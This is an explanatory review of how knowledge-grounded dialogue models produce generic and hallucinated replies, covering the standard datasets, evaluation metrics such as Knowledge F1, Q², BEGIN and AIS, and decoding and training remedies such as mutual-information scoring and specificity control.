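# Generic and hallucinated replies in knowledge-grounded dialogue models

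## Background: dialogue models that speak from a source text

A knowledge-grounded dialogue model is a language model whose replies in a conversation should each draw on a source text, such as a Wikipedia passage, that a person supplies or a search system retrieves. Researchers began giving dialogue models source texts because the earliest neural ones, which learned from conversations alone, wrote fluent replies that contained very little information. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, list the overuse of "I don't know" among the first complaints about these models.

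A source passage gives a dialogue model material to talk about and a standard of accuracy. This has helped somewhat, but models that receive a passage still produce generic replies, which are vague, have no factual content and would fit many conversations. They also produce hallucinated replies, which contain something the passage does not support. Changes that reduce one of these failures often increase the other.

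### From conversation to reply

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes an exchange about the French footballer Thierry Henry. One speaker calls Henry an all-time favourite and asks, "What about you?" BART, a pretrained language model with about 400 million parameters, first answered from the conversation alone. It replied that Henry "was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams". When the researchers added a retrieval system, which searches Wikipedia and puts the passages it finds into the model's input, the reply gave the correct birth year, 1977.

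Both replies came out of the same loop. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, write the model's output at step *t* as

$$p(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, including the other speaker's last message, *k* is the source passage, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the reply so far. For every word in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "He was born in", a model whose passage gives the birth year as 1977 might put 0.6 on 1977 and almost nothing on 1931. A decoding rule picks one word and adds it to the reply, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. Without a passage, *k* drops out of the formula and the year has to come from parametric knowledge,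 which is what the model stored in its weights during training.

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next word. Beam search extends several partial replies in parallel and returns the one with the highest joint probability. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same input can produce different replies.

The probabilities themselves come from training. A model first goes through pretraining on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of that pretrained model on example conversations, in which a person wrote each reply with a source text to hand. For each example, the procedure adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood:

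$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})$$

where *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub> are the words of the person's reply. A word to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes probability towards the words that people used. Papers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of its average per word, where lower is better.

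The formula contains no term for faithfulness. The passage is only an input, and the target is whatever the person typed, whether or not the passage supports it. Each conversation also has only one target, although people could answer the remark about Henry in hundreds of sensible ways.

### The three standard datasets

What a model learns in fine-tuning therefore depends on how people wrote the example replies. Much of the research on generic and hallucinated replies uses three English datasets of conversations between crowd workers.

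To build the *Wizard of Wikipedia* dataset, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired workers as an "apprentice" and a "wizard". The apprentice played a curious learner and saw only the conversation. Before each turn, a retrieval system also showed the wizard the first paragraphs of the seven Wikipedia articles that best matched the last two turns, and the first ten sentences of the article on the chosen topic. The wizard clicked on the sentence most relevant to the reply, or on "no sentence used", and then typed the reply. The instructions told wizards to make the knowledge engaging and not to parrot it. The dataset has 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues kept 58 topics out of the training data for an "unseen" test set.

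*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduced CMU-DoG, a Carnegie Mellon University dataset of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. Each film had a four-part document, with basic facts and reviews in the first part and a key scene in each of the other three. A new part appeared every few turns. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker could read the document and had to persuade the other to watch or skip the film. In the other 1,984, both could read it. The rules barred workers with the document from using outside knowledge, but when both had it, the instructions also asked them to show whether they liked the film, an opinion they could not get from the document. Zhou and colleagues scored each conversation by its word overlap with the document and classed 1,443, about a third, as low quality because they overlapped so little. They still trained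 their own models on the whole dataset.

Topical-Chat, which dates from 2019, has no fixed roles. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023), in *Topical-Chat*, gave both workers reading sets made up of Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and, usually, a Washington Post article, and asked them to chat for at least 20 turns. In two of the four configurations, the partners read identical material, either with or without the article. In the third they had different fun facts, and in the fourth they had different versions of the Wikipedia introductions. The workers marked where the content of each message came from, and one of the options was "Personal Knowledge". The dataset contains 11,319 conversations and 248,014 utterances, according to *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), the report on a competition that used it.

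The ticks in Topical-Chat marked whole sections of the reading set, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues later matched each turn to the source sentence whose words were closest to the person's reply. The "source" of a Topical-Chat reply is therefore an educated guess, whereas in Wizard of Wikipedia the wizard chose it.

The amount of source text per turn also varies widely. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) report lengths of 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 300 for Topical-Chat. They audited samples from all three datasets and found unsupported content in more than 60% of the replies.

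### Five kinds of reply

For that audit, Dziri and colleagues sorted replies into five classes by how they related to the source passage. Suppose the passage for the Henry exchange reads, "Thierry Henry, born on 17 August 1977, is a French football coach and former player." Each invented reply below to "What about you?" belongs to one class.

| Class | Reply | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|
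| Faithful | "Your favourite is a coach these days. Did you see him back when he was playing?" | The passage supports every claim about Henry. |
| Generic | "Oh, that's nice! Tell me more." | The reply has no factual content and would fit almost any remark. |
| Hallucinated | "The best there is! He was born in 1931 and grew up in England." | The passage supports none of it. |
| Partly hallucinated | "I love him too! He was born in 1977." | The passage supports the year but not the feeling. |
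| Copying | "Thierry Henry, born on 17 August 1977, is a French football coach and former player." | The passage supports all of it, but the reply ignores the question. |

Dziri and colleagues call the last class "uncooperative" and define it somewhat more broadly than copying. It includes any supported reply that breaks the norms of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975, so deliberately misleading replies also count. But when they examined one model with many uncooperative replies, most of those replies repeated large chunks of the passage or all of it.

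This scheme counts personal feelings and experiences as hallucinations unless they can be traced to the passage. That may seem harsh for the partly hallucinated reply, since a friendly person might say it and it is close to what BART wrote with retrieval, which Shuster and colleagues present as an improvement. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a corrected version of part of Wizard of Wikipedia, gives a similar example. A wizard whose passage defined surfing wrote "I absolutely love to surf" and then paraphrased the definition, and the annotators labelled the reply a partial hallucination. BART's "I love him too!" would probably get the same label.

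The question is hard to answer from the passage because it asks for an opinion and the passage contains none. The human wizard in the original exchange answered "He was good", which the passage does not support. In *FaithDial*, the wizard has to answer as a bot, admit when the passage lacks the answer, and continue the conversation with what the passage does contain. This keeps the reply faithful to the passage but leaves less room for small talk.

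*FaithDial* also formally defines a reply *u* as faithful to a body of knowledge *K* if *K* has a non-empty subset Γ such that Γ ⊨ *u*. That is, the source must contain one or more statements that, if all true, guarantee that the reply is true. Because Γ must be non-empty, a reply has to rest on at least one fact. "Oh, that's nice!" asserts nothing false about Henry, but it rests on no fact and so is not faithful. A model can therefore avoid hallucination by being vague without becoming any more faithful.

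### Faithful and factual

A reply is faithful if its source passage supports it, and factual if it is true. "He is Arsenal's record goalscorer" is true of Henry, but the one-sentence passage does not mention Arsenal, so the reply is factual but hallucinated. Dziri, Milton and colleagues explicitly label such a reply hallucinated "even if it is true in the real world".

Shuster and colleagues use the word differently. They asked their annotators whether some of the output was "factually incorrect", which is a question about the world. By their standard, neither the Arsenal reply nor "I love him too!" is a hallucination. Hallucination rates from the two groups measure different things, so a reader cannot compare them.

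CMU-DoG contains an example of the opposite case, a faithful reply that is false. The document on the film *Inception* gives its year as 2009, but the film came out in 2010. A worker who had the document told the other speaker that "it came out in 2009". The partner, who could not see the document, agreed that 2009 was a while back. Sources also go out of date. Another retrieval model that Shuster and colleagues tested called Henry the current manager of the French club Monaco. Their copy of Wikipedia dated from his time as manager, which had ended in January 2019, two years before the paper.

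Yang and colleagues, whose paper introduces a decoding method named DoGe, state as a theorem that every faithful reply is factual, while a factual reply need not be faithful. The Arsenal reply shows that the second half is right. For the first half, they argue that if a reply follows from statements in the source, and the source is part of world knowledge, then the reply follows from world knowledge too. But the *Inception* document is not part of world knowledge, so the theorem holds only for true sources. Yang and colleagues concede this in their ethics statement, where they warn that DoGe is prone to produce misinformation when its source contains false information.

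It also depends on the strict definition of faithfulness. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues describe a faithful reply more loosely, as one that is consistent with the source and does not conflict with it. The false reply "Henry scored 900 goals for Arsenal" would meet that looser definition, because nothing in the one-sentence passage contradicts it.

### From fine-tuned models to assistants with search

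The model that produced the Henry replies is tiny by current standards, but the field had already changed a lot by the time it was built. Galetzka and colleagues trace the field back to 2011, when researchers adapted statistical machine translation to "translate" a Twitter message into a reply, training on 1.3 million message pairs. Recurrent neural networks came next and took more of the conversation as input. Teams then fine-tuned pretrained models such as GPT on dialogue.

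As models grew, they stored more knowledge in their weights and depended less on a passage to sound informed. *A Unified Pre-training Framework for Conversational AI* (2021) reports a three-way tie for first place in the Topical-Chat competition. Two of the tied entries were versions of PLATO-2, a large dialogue model, one with the supplied facts in its input and one without. The version without the facts was evidently competitive, though the human evaluation covered only 100 samples, too few to show that the facts made no difference.

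In 2024, Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-chat, a general chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it themselves. They put an instruction, three example exchanges and the source passage into its input. General assistants now also run web searches and write from the pages they find. The task has the same form, but *k* now stands for web pages that nobody has vetted, so it is harder to assume the source is true than it was with a Wikipedia paragraph.

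The older datasets remain in use. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), for instance, compares simulated conversations with human ones from Topical-Chat. Much of the controlled evidence on generic and hallucinated replies still comes from the smaller fine-tuned models, and it may not fully apply to an assistant that wasn't trained on these conversations.

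## How generic and hallucinated replies are measured

Researchers usually measure genericness across a set of replies by counting how often a model repeats itself. They measure hallucination one reply at a time by comparing each reply with its source passage. A model can score well on either measure in undesirable ways, such as copying the passage or making no checkable claims.

### Counting repeated phrases

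Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced the most common measure of genericness, distinct-*n*. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and distinct-*n* is the share of *n*-grams in a model's replies that are different from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

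Suppose a model writes two replies, "i do not know" and "i do not think so". Together they contain seven bigrams (two-word runs), but "i do" and "do not" each occur twice, so only five are different. Distinct-2 divides the number of different bigrams by the total number of bigrams, which gives 5/7, or 0.71. Li and colleagues divide by the number of words instead, which gives 5/9, or 0.56. A reader has to know which version a paper uses before comparing its scores with another paper's.

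The score also falls as the sample grows. If the model gave the same two replies to two more people, there would be 14 bigrams but still only five different ones, so distinct-2 would halve to 0.36. Real replies repeat less exactly, but common pairs such as "of the" keep recurring while new pairs get rarer, so a thousand replies will score lower than a hundred from the same model. Long replies tend to score lower than short ones for the same reason, so Li and colleagues overcorrected when they divided by length to avoid favouring long replies.

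*N*-gram entropy also takes account of how evenly a model uses its phrases:

$$H_n = -\sum_{g} p(g)\,\log_2 p(g)$$

Here *p*(*g*) is the share of all *n*-grams that are *g*. In the example, two bigrams each have a share of 2/7 and three each have 1/7, which gives 2.24 bits. Seven different bigrams would give 2.81 bits.

Entropy can distinguish models that have the same distinct-*n* score. If two models each produce 100 bigrams of ten different kinds, distinct-2 is 0.10 for both. A model that uses every kind ten times has an entropy of 3.32 bits, while one that uses one kind 91 times and the rest once each has an entropy of 0.72 bits, because it mostly repeats a stock phrase. Small samples tend to raise distinct-*n* but lower entropy, which cannot exceed log<sub>2</sub> *N* for *N* bigrams. A fair comparison on either measure needs the same prompts and roughly the same total number of words.

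Neither measure accounts for meaning. Li and colleagues found that one technique increased the variety of words but not of content, so that a model might say "I haven't a clue" instead of "I don't know". Their best system, which favours replies specific to the message, had a lower distinct-2 than an older system based on statistical machine translation (0.270 against 0.351). But when five judges compared the two systems' replies to each of 1,000 Twitter messages, with instructions to prefer the more specific reply, they preferred Li and colleagues' system. Random words from a dictionary would score higher than both systems. A model that copied its source passages from Wikipedia would also score well, because the passages themselves use varied words.

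Distinct-*n* and entropy do not directly test whether a reply would fit many conversations. Galetzka and colleagues found no well-established metric for this in work up to 2022, but they propose a formula:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{C' \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{f(c, C)}{f(c, C')}$$

where *f*(*c*, *C*) is the probability that a model gives to reply *c* in its actual conversation *C*, and 𝒞 is a random set of other conversations. "Tell me more" is about as probable in one conversation as in another, so it would score near 1. A remark about Thierry Henry's coaching would score far higher. Unlike distinct-*n*, the formula works on a single reply, but it depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, and one conversation in which the reply is almost impossible can dominate the average.

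### Asking people whether the source supports the reply

Researchers check automatic measures of hallucination against human judgement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-stage protocol for making these judgements, called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS).

In the first stage, a rater sees the conversation and the reply, but not the source, and decides whether all of the reply is understandable. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source because a rater who could see it might use it to fill in a vague pronoun. In the second stage, the rater also sees the source and decides whether one could accurately say "according to the source" and then state the reply's content. Raters interpret the reply using the conversation, so they read "He was 25 years old" as a claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album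 *Wonderwall Music* came out. A single unsupported detail fails the whole reply. Five raters judge each reply, and the majority decides.

The raters agreed well on Wizard of Wikipedia, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The protocol also passed a sanity check on a question-answering dataset. About 87% of understandable answers passed the second stage when the model had received the source document, compared with 22% to 25% when it had not. Two of the researchers rated 50 of the answers themselves and were somewhat stricter than the raters, for instance when a document referred only to "mayer" and the answer was about John Mayer.

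AIS measures only whether sources support a text, so ranking by AIS alone can put people below models. In Wizard of Wikipedia conversations where the last speaker had asked a question, the sources fully supported only 15.6% of the human wizards' replies, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned T5 model and 92.4% for a T5 model with extra controls for faithfulness. Copying also scores well. When Rashkin and colleagues applied AIS to news summaries, a system that only copies sentences from the article scored 99.4%, while the journalists' highlights scored 54.1%.

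The protocol is also slow. Even practised raters took 73 seconds per item on the conversational tasks, so five raters spend a combined six minutes or so on each reply. That is fine for a final test of a few hundred replies, but too slow for choosing between dozens of model settings.

### Word overlap with the passage

Knowledge F1 is the cheapest substitute. It takes in a reply and the passage that the human speaker used, and returns their word overlap. Precision *P* is the share of the reply's words that occur in the passage, recall *R* is the share of the passage's words that occur in the reply, and

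$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which papers usually multiply by 100. Take the one-sentence passage about Henry from the previous section, which has 15 words, and copy it with 1931 in place of 1977. Fourteen words still match, so this false reply scores 93. The faithful reply, "Your favourite is a coach these days. Did you see him back when he was playing?", shares only "is", "a" and "coach" with the passage and scores 19.

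For *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) had people examine 800 replies from a GPT-2 model that drew on a database of linked facts. The most common hallucination was a wrong name or thing that resembled the right one.

Shuster and colleagues, who introduced Knowledge F1, report two baselines that need no model. On Wizard of Wikipedia, repeating the passage scores 100, and the human reply scores 35.9. Their BART model scored 17.7 without a passage and 61.2 with the passage the human had used. Somewhere between those two scores, further increases start to reflect copying rather than better use of the source. On CMU-DoG, where the documents are long, human replies score only 5.2, less than the 6.6 of a BART model given no document.

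Knowledge F1 can still be informative when models are far from copying their source text. When Shuster and colleagues gave one model 25 retrieved passages instead of five, perplexity and overlap with the human reply both improved. But Knowledge F1 fell, and the share of replies in which people found a hallucination rose from 17.0% to 21.5%.

### Entailment and question answering

An entailment classifier takes two texts and labels the first as entailing the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. When the first text is the passage and the second is the reply, entailment is nearly the definition of faithfulness. But a chat reply often mixes a claim with an opinion, a question and small talk, and the classifier has to give the whole reply one label.

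Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, split the check into smaller parts. One of their examples is the reply "coffee is very acidic", with a passage that describes coffee as slightly acidic. Q² then works as follows:

1. A parser marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, here "coffee".
2. A question-generation model writes a question to which the marked phrase is the answer: "What is very acidic?"
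3. A question-answering model tries the question on the reply itself. If the answer isn't the marked phrase, Q² drops the question. It also drops questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your" in them, so as to skip opinions.
4. The same model tries the question on the passage. Here it finds no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1. Otherwise an entailment classifier compares them, with 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and the word overlap if it finds neither. A question with no answer in the passage scores 0, as in this case.

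The reply's score is the average of its questions' scores. If no questions remain after step 3, Q² applies the entailment classifier to the whole reply and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

Honovich and colleagues labelled 1,088 replies from two Wizard of Wikipedia systems as consistent or inconsistent with the passage. With a cut-off at 0.5, Q² matched 77.3% of the labels, while an entailment classifier alone matched 65.3%. They also simulated systems in which 5% to 25% of the replies were inconsistent, and there Q² had an average correlation of 0.98 with the human labels. Averaging over 350 replies hides most of the errors on single replies, however, so even plain word overlap reached 0.88. On 260 Topical-Chat replies, Q² had a correlation of 0.46 with human ratings of how well a reply used its knowledge, which is a slightly different question from consistency. Q² seems better at ranking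 systems than at judging single replies.

Q² is weakest at handling small talk. It produced no usable question for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, compared with 6% to 8% of the labelled ones. "Sounds good" would probably get the fallback score of 0.5, which is higher than the score for a reply that gives a wrong date. "I love him too! He was born in 1977" could get the full score of 1, since Q² discards questions about "I". This filter also misses some opinions. One system wrote that purple was its favourite colour and lies between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?" with "my favorite color" as the expected answer, and lowered the reply's score.

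### What BEGIN found

A metric can agree with people on average for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN to test for this. The benchmark contains about 12,000 replies from four models, each trained separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat. Three raters labelled every reply as fully supported, not fully supported or generic. About 70% were not fully supported, and 6% were generic.

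Dziri and colleagues then sorted the replies by how much text they copied from the passage and ran eight metrics on them, including word overlap, similarity of meaning, Q² and entailment classifiers. On every metric that gives a score, unsupported replies with a lot of copied text scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. The classifiers also often accepted unsupported replies that shared many words with the passage. So the problem in the Henry example with the wrong birth year isn't limited to Knowledge F1. Q² did best, and was the only metric that clearly separated supported from unsupported replies among those that copied little.

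The metrics also got worse with longer sources. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, supported replies got nearly the same scores as unsupported ones. This matters a lot for assistants that write from whole web pages, which are longer still.

No classifier exceeded an F1 of 46% across the three labels. The scores slightly understate the performance of classifiers trained on standard entailment data. Dziri and colleagues counted the label "neither entailed nor contradicted" as a prediction of "generic", but it is also the correct label for an invented detail that the passage does not mention. Their own classifier, trained directly on the three labels, did not have this problem but still reached only 45.9%.

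Q² gave generic replies about the same scores as unsupported ones, and the measures of word overlap and similarity typically scored generic replies lower. Dziri and colleagues think generic replies should score higher than unsupported ones, because answering "I don't know" does less harm than making something up.

### Critics

A critic is a classifier trained on labelled dialogue to detect hallucinated replies. In *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues trained one on about 14,000 hallucinated replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and 20,000 faithful ones, many of them corrections written by annotators. Given a passage and a reply, it labels the reply "faithful" or "hallucinated". It was right 86.5% of the time on its own test set and 71.6% of the time on BEGIN, where a classifier trained on standard entailment data scored 61.1%. The BEGIN result is less impressive than it looks, because a critic that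 rejected every reply would have done at least as well if the test had the same mix of labels as the published benchmark.

Dziri and colleagues also had people rate 200 replies from each of several T5 models, so one can compare the critic's hallucination rates with human ones:

| Training data | Test data | Critic | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| FaithDial | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
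| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| FaithDial | Topical-Chat | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% |
| FaithDial | CMU-DoG | 21.8% | 48.4% |

The critic ranks the better model higher in each pair but overestimates the difference. On CMU-DoG, it measured an improvement of 74 percentage points, while people found 20. The largest relative gap was for a T5 model with an additional training objective that discourages hallucinated replies. The critic flagged 1.4% of its replies and people flagged 19.9%. A critic is a poor final test for a model that shares its training data, and these two were trained on much the same faithful and hallucinated examples. The model may therefore have learned the features the critic detects, such as the bot-like phrasing of the corrected replies.

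### Language-model judges

Many researchers now give the source and a claim to a large general model and ask it whether the source supports the claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges on 12 sets of human-labelled claims. The average scores were 76.1 for GPT-4o, 82.1 for o3, 83.0 for GPT-4.1 and 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. GPT-4o's scores varied widely, with 62.3 on one set of news summaries and 86.9 on another task.

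FaithLens (December 2025) is a specialised judge with 8 billion parameters. It takes a document and a claim, and returns a verdict with a written explanation. Its average score was higher than those of o3 and GPT-5.2, at much lower cost. These general models are now about a year old, so the ranking may well have changed, but the result shows that a good judge can be small enough to run on every reply.

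To train FaithLens, Si and colleagues had a larger model write explanations for labelled claims. They discarded examples where that model got the label wrong or where the explanation did not make the right label more probable. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct verdict and another for an explanation that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. An explanation that merely gives the right answer could earn the second reward. So although a convincing explanation from FaithLens can help readers find an error, it isn't independent evidence that the verdict is right.

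The 12 tasks cover summaries, fact-checking and answers to questions, but not chat replies like those in BEGIN. It's unclear how much of the accuracy carries over to a reply such as "I love him too! He was born in 1977", where the judge first has to identify which parts are claims. A judge that checks only for unsupported claims would also accept a generic reply such as "Tell me more".

### Telling a good reply from a copied or evasive one

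The five replies to the Henry fan from the previous section show which measures are needed together.

| Reply | Knowledge F1 | Longest copied run | Does the passage support it? | Does it respond to the other speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 19 | 2 words | Yes | Yes |
| Generic | 0 | 0 words | Makes no claim | Barely |
| Hallucinated | 21 | 1 word | No | Yes |
| Partly hallucinated | 17 | 1 word | In part | Yes |
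| Copying | 100 | 15 words | Yes | No |

Knowledge F1 is slightly higher for one hallucinated reply than for the faithful one. A check for support rules out both hallucinated replies but passes the copying one. Only the faithful reply passes both this check and a check that it responds to the conversation. Unless the support check includes a separate "generic" label, as in BEGIN, a reply with no claims must be labeled "supported" or "unsupported".

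People can rate responsiveness reliably. In the *FaithDial* evaluation, raters scored each faithful reply from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, meaning whether it fits the previous turn and tries to help, and for how far it reworded the source, with high agreement on both. Among the models trained on FaithDial, the one with controls that encourage word overlap had a hallucination rate of 20.8%, almost as low as the best model's 19.9%. It also scored slightly higher than the best model on Q², but much lower on cooperativeness (2.55 against 3.79) and rewording (1.42 against 2.92). Without these two human ratings, Dziri and colleagues would have had little reason to prefer the model with the lowest hallucination rate.

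The choice of denominator also matters, because a hallucination rate calculated over all replies can favour an evasive model. Suppose one model answers 100 questions with 70 good replies and 30 hallucinated ones, and another gives 10 good replies, 85 generic ones and 5 hallucinated ones. The second model has a hallucination rate of 5%, against 30% for the first, but it gives a good reply only a seventh as often. The most informative single measure is the share of all turns with a reply that is both supported and responsive, reported alongside separate rates for hallucinated, generic and copying replies. Distinct-*n* and entropy can help detect a model that gives many people the same reply, provided the prompts and total reply length are the same for each model compared.

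A person or language model rating responsiveness should see the passage as well as the conversation, because "I don't know" is evasive if the passage contains the answer but correct if it doesn't.

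## Why models give generic replies

Suppose 100 people reply to the same message. Ten write exactly "I don't know much about that", and the other 90 each write something different and informative. A model that learned perfectly from these replies would give the bland reply a probability of 10% and each informative reply 1%. A search for the most probable reply would therefore always return the bland one, even though 90% of people wrote something informative.

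Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people give each reply. In this example they match exactly, so the problem comes from the rule that picks one reply, not from training. Sampling at temperature 1 would give the bland reply only 10% of the time.

Real models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained a model on film subtitles, where 0.45% of lines contain "I don't know". When they searched for its most probable replies to lines from film scripts, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the output. For "How old are you?", the model ranked "I don't know", "I'm fine" and "I'm not sure" above "Twenty-five". People give dozens of different ages but dodge the question in much the same words, so a stock evasion can be more probable than any particular age.

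A more thorough search for the most probable reply can make replies more generic. On Twitter messages, Li and colleagues' model had a distinct-2 score, which is higher for more varied replies, of 0.107 with a beam search that kept 200 partial replies and 0.148 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding often misses the most probable reply, and some of the replies it finds instead are more varied.

### Scoring how well a reply fits its message

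"I don't know much about that" is a likely reply to this message, but it is also a likely reply to thousands of others. Li and colleagues therefore proposed scoring a reply *y* to a message *x* by their mutual information, which measures how much more likely the reply is with this message than in general:

$$\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

They added a weight λ to control how strongly the score penalises common replies:

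$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

With λ at 0, this is the ordinary search for the most probable reply. The score also has a two-way form. By Bayes' rule, log *p*(*y*) equals log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*) − log *p*(*x* | *y*), and substituting this gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

Li and colleagues drop the last term because it is the same for every candidate reply and so can't affect the ranking. The remaining terms combine how likely the reply is given the message with how likely the message is given the reply. A second model, trained with messages and replies swapped, estimates the second probability.

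To put numbers on this, let the bland reply make up 5% of all replies to all messages and one informative reply 0.01%. Let the message itself make up 0.1% of messages. With λ at 0.5 and natural logarithms:

| | Bland reply | Informative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the message | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability across all messages | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of the message given the reply | 0.002 | 0.10 |
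| Ordinary score, log *p*(*y* \| *x*) | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Mutual-information score | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| Two-way score | −4.26 | −3.45 |

The informative reply now beats the bland one by 0.80 on either version of the new score, but in this example the bland reply still wins when the weight λ is below about 0.37.

Both versions are awkward to use in practice. Subtracting log *p*(*y*) penalises fluent language along with bland language, and Li and colleagues found that it produced ungrammatical replies. They therefore limited the penalty to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. The two-way score depends on how well a reply predicts its message, which can be computed only once the reply is finished. Li and colleagues therefore generated a long list of candidates by ordinary beam search and then reranked it. They changed only the decoding and trained the models in the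 usual way.

The results below also include BLEU, which measures overlap with replies that people wrote.

| | Twitter distinct-2 | Twitter BLEU | Subtitles distinct-2 | Subtitles BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 0.107 | 4.31 | 0.014 | 1.28 |
| Mutual-information score | 0.175 | 4.86 | 0.066 | 1.74 |
| Two-way score with reranking | 0.270 | 5.22 | 0.030 | 1.44 |

Reranking did best on Twitter but fell behind on subtitles, where the ordinary model gave its blandest replies. A reranker can only choose from the candidates that beam search gives it. For "What is your name?", the subtitle model's top candidates included "I don't know", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir". If the whole list is like this, reranking can't produce a better reply. Penalising common replies during the search avoids this problem because it changes which candidates the search keeps.

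Neither score measures whether a reply is true. With the mutual-information approach, the top candidates for "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Five", and those for "What is your name?" included "Blue!" and "Peter". These are more specific than "I don't know", but the model has no age or name, so these answers are made up. Similarly, if the question were when Thierry Henry was born, a wrong year would be as specific to the question as the right one, so a penalty on bland replies could easily replace an empty reply with a hallucinated one.

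### Filtering, specificity control and training against bland replies

Another approach is to remove bland replies from the training data. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) detected them by measuring how varied the messages before each reply are. They calculated each reply's entropy from the share of its appearances that follow each message. A reply that appears four times after four different messages has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0. They did the same for messages, using the replies that follow them, so "What did you do today?" scores high and "What color is the sky?" scores low.

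Csaky and colleagues filtered DailyDialog, a dataset of 90,000 everyday utterances, by removing pairs in which the entropy exceeded 1 bit. Filtering by reply removed 7% of the data, and filtering by either side removed 12%. They compared the resulting models on 17 automatic measures and concluded that filtering produced more diverse replies and better conversation. However, they did not ask people to judge the replies. They noticed that many of the measures kept improving after the model had begun to overfit, and they could not tell whether the replies were getting better. This makes the claim about conversation quality hard to rely on, though the gain in variety is plausible.

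The simplest version of the filter also misses bland replies that differ slightly in wording. About 87% of DailyDialog utterances had an entropy of 0, mostly because people rarely repeat themselves exactly. Csaky and colleagues tried grouping utterances by meaning, which brought together many versions of "How are you?" with different names but also produced one cluster of more than 5,000 unrelated utterances that they had to leave unfiltered. Filtering by message has the drawback of removing the open-ended questions for which a model most needs practice in being specific.

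In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) made the specificity of a model's replies adjustable. They measured specificity by how rare a reply's words are. If *R* is the number of replies in the dataset and *c<sub>w</sub>* is the number that contain word *w*, the word's rarity is log(*R*/*c<sub>w</sub>*), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They tried two ways of using this measure. Weighted decoding adds a bonus for rare words when the model picks each word. Conditional training labels each training reply with the average rarity of its words, so that a person can later request a level.

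In one example, the ordinary model replied to the message "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment" with "That sounds like a lot of fun!" A moderate bonus for specificity added the question "How long have you been studying?" A larger bonus produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and the largest produced gibberish. Conditional training was safer but changed the replies less. Its most specific setting gave "That sounds like a rewarding career!", which would suit a student of almost any subject.

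Word rarity is therefore a rough proxy for content, but it still helped in combination with other controls. When See and colleagues tuned specificity, repetition and question-asking together, people found the conversations significantly more engaging than those with the uncontrolled model. Their best model matched a 2018 competition winner that was trained on much more data. All their specificity experiments also controlled repetition, so the gain can't be attributed to specificity alone.

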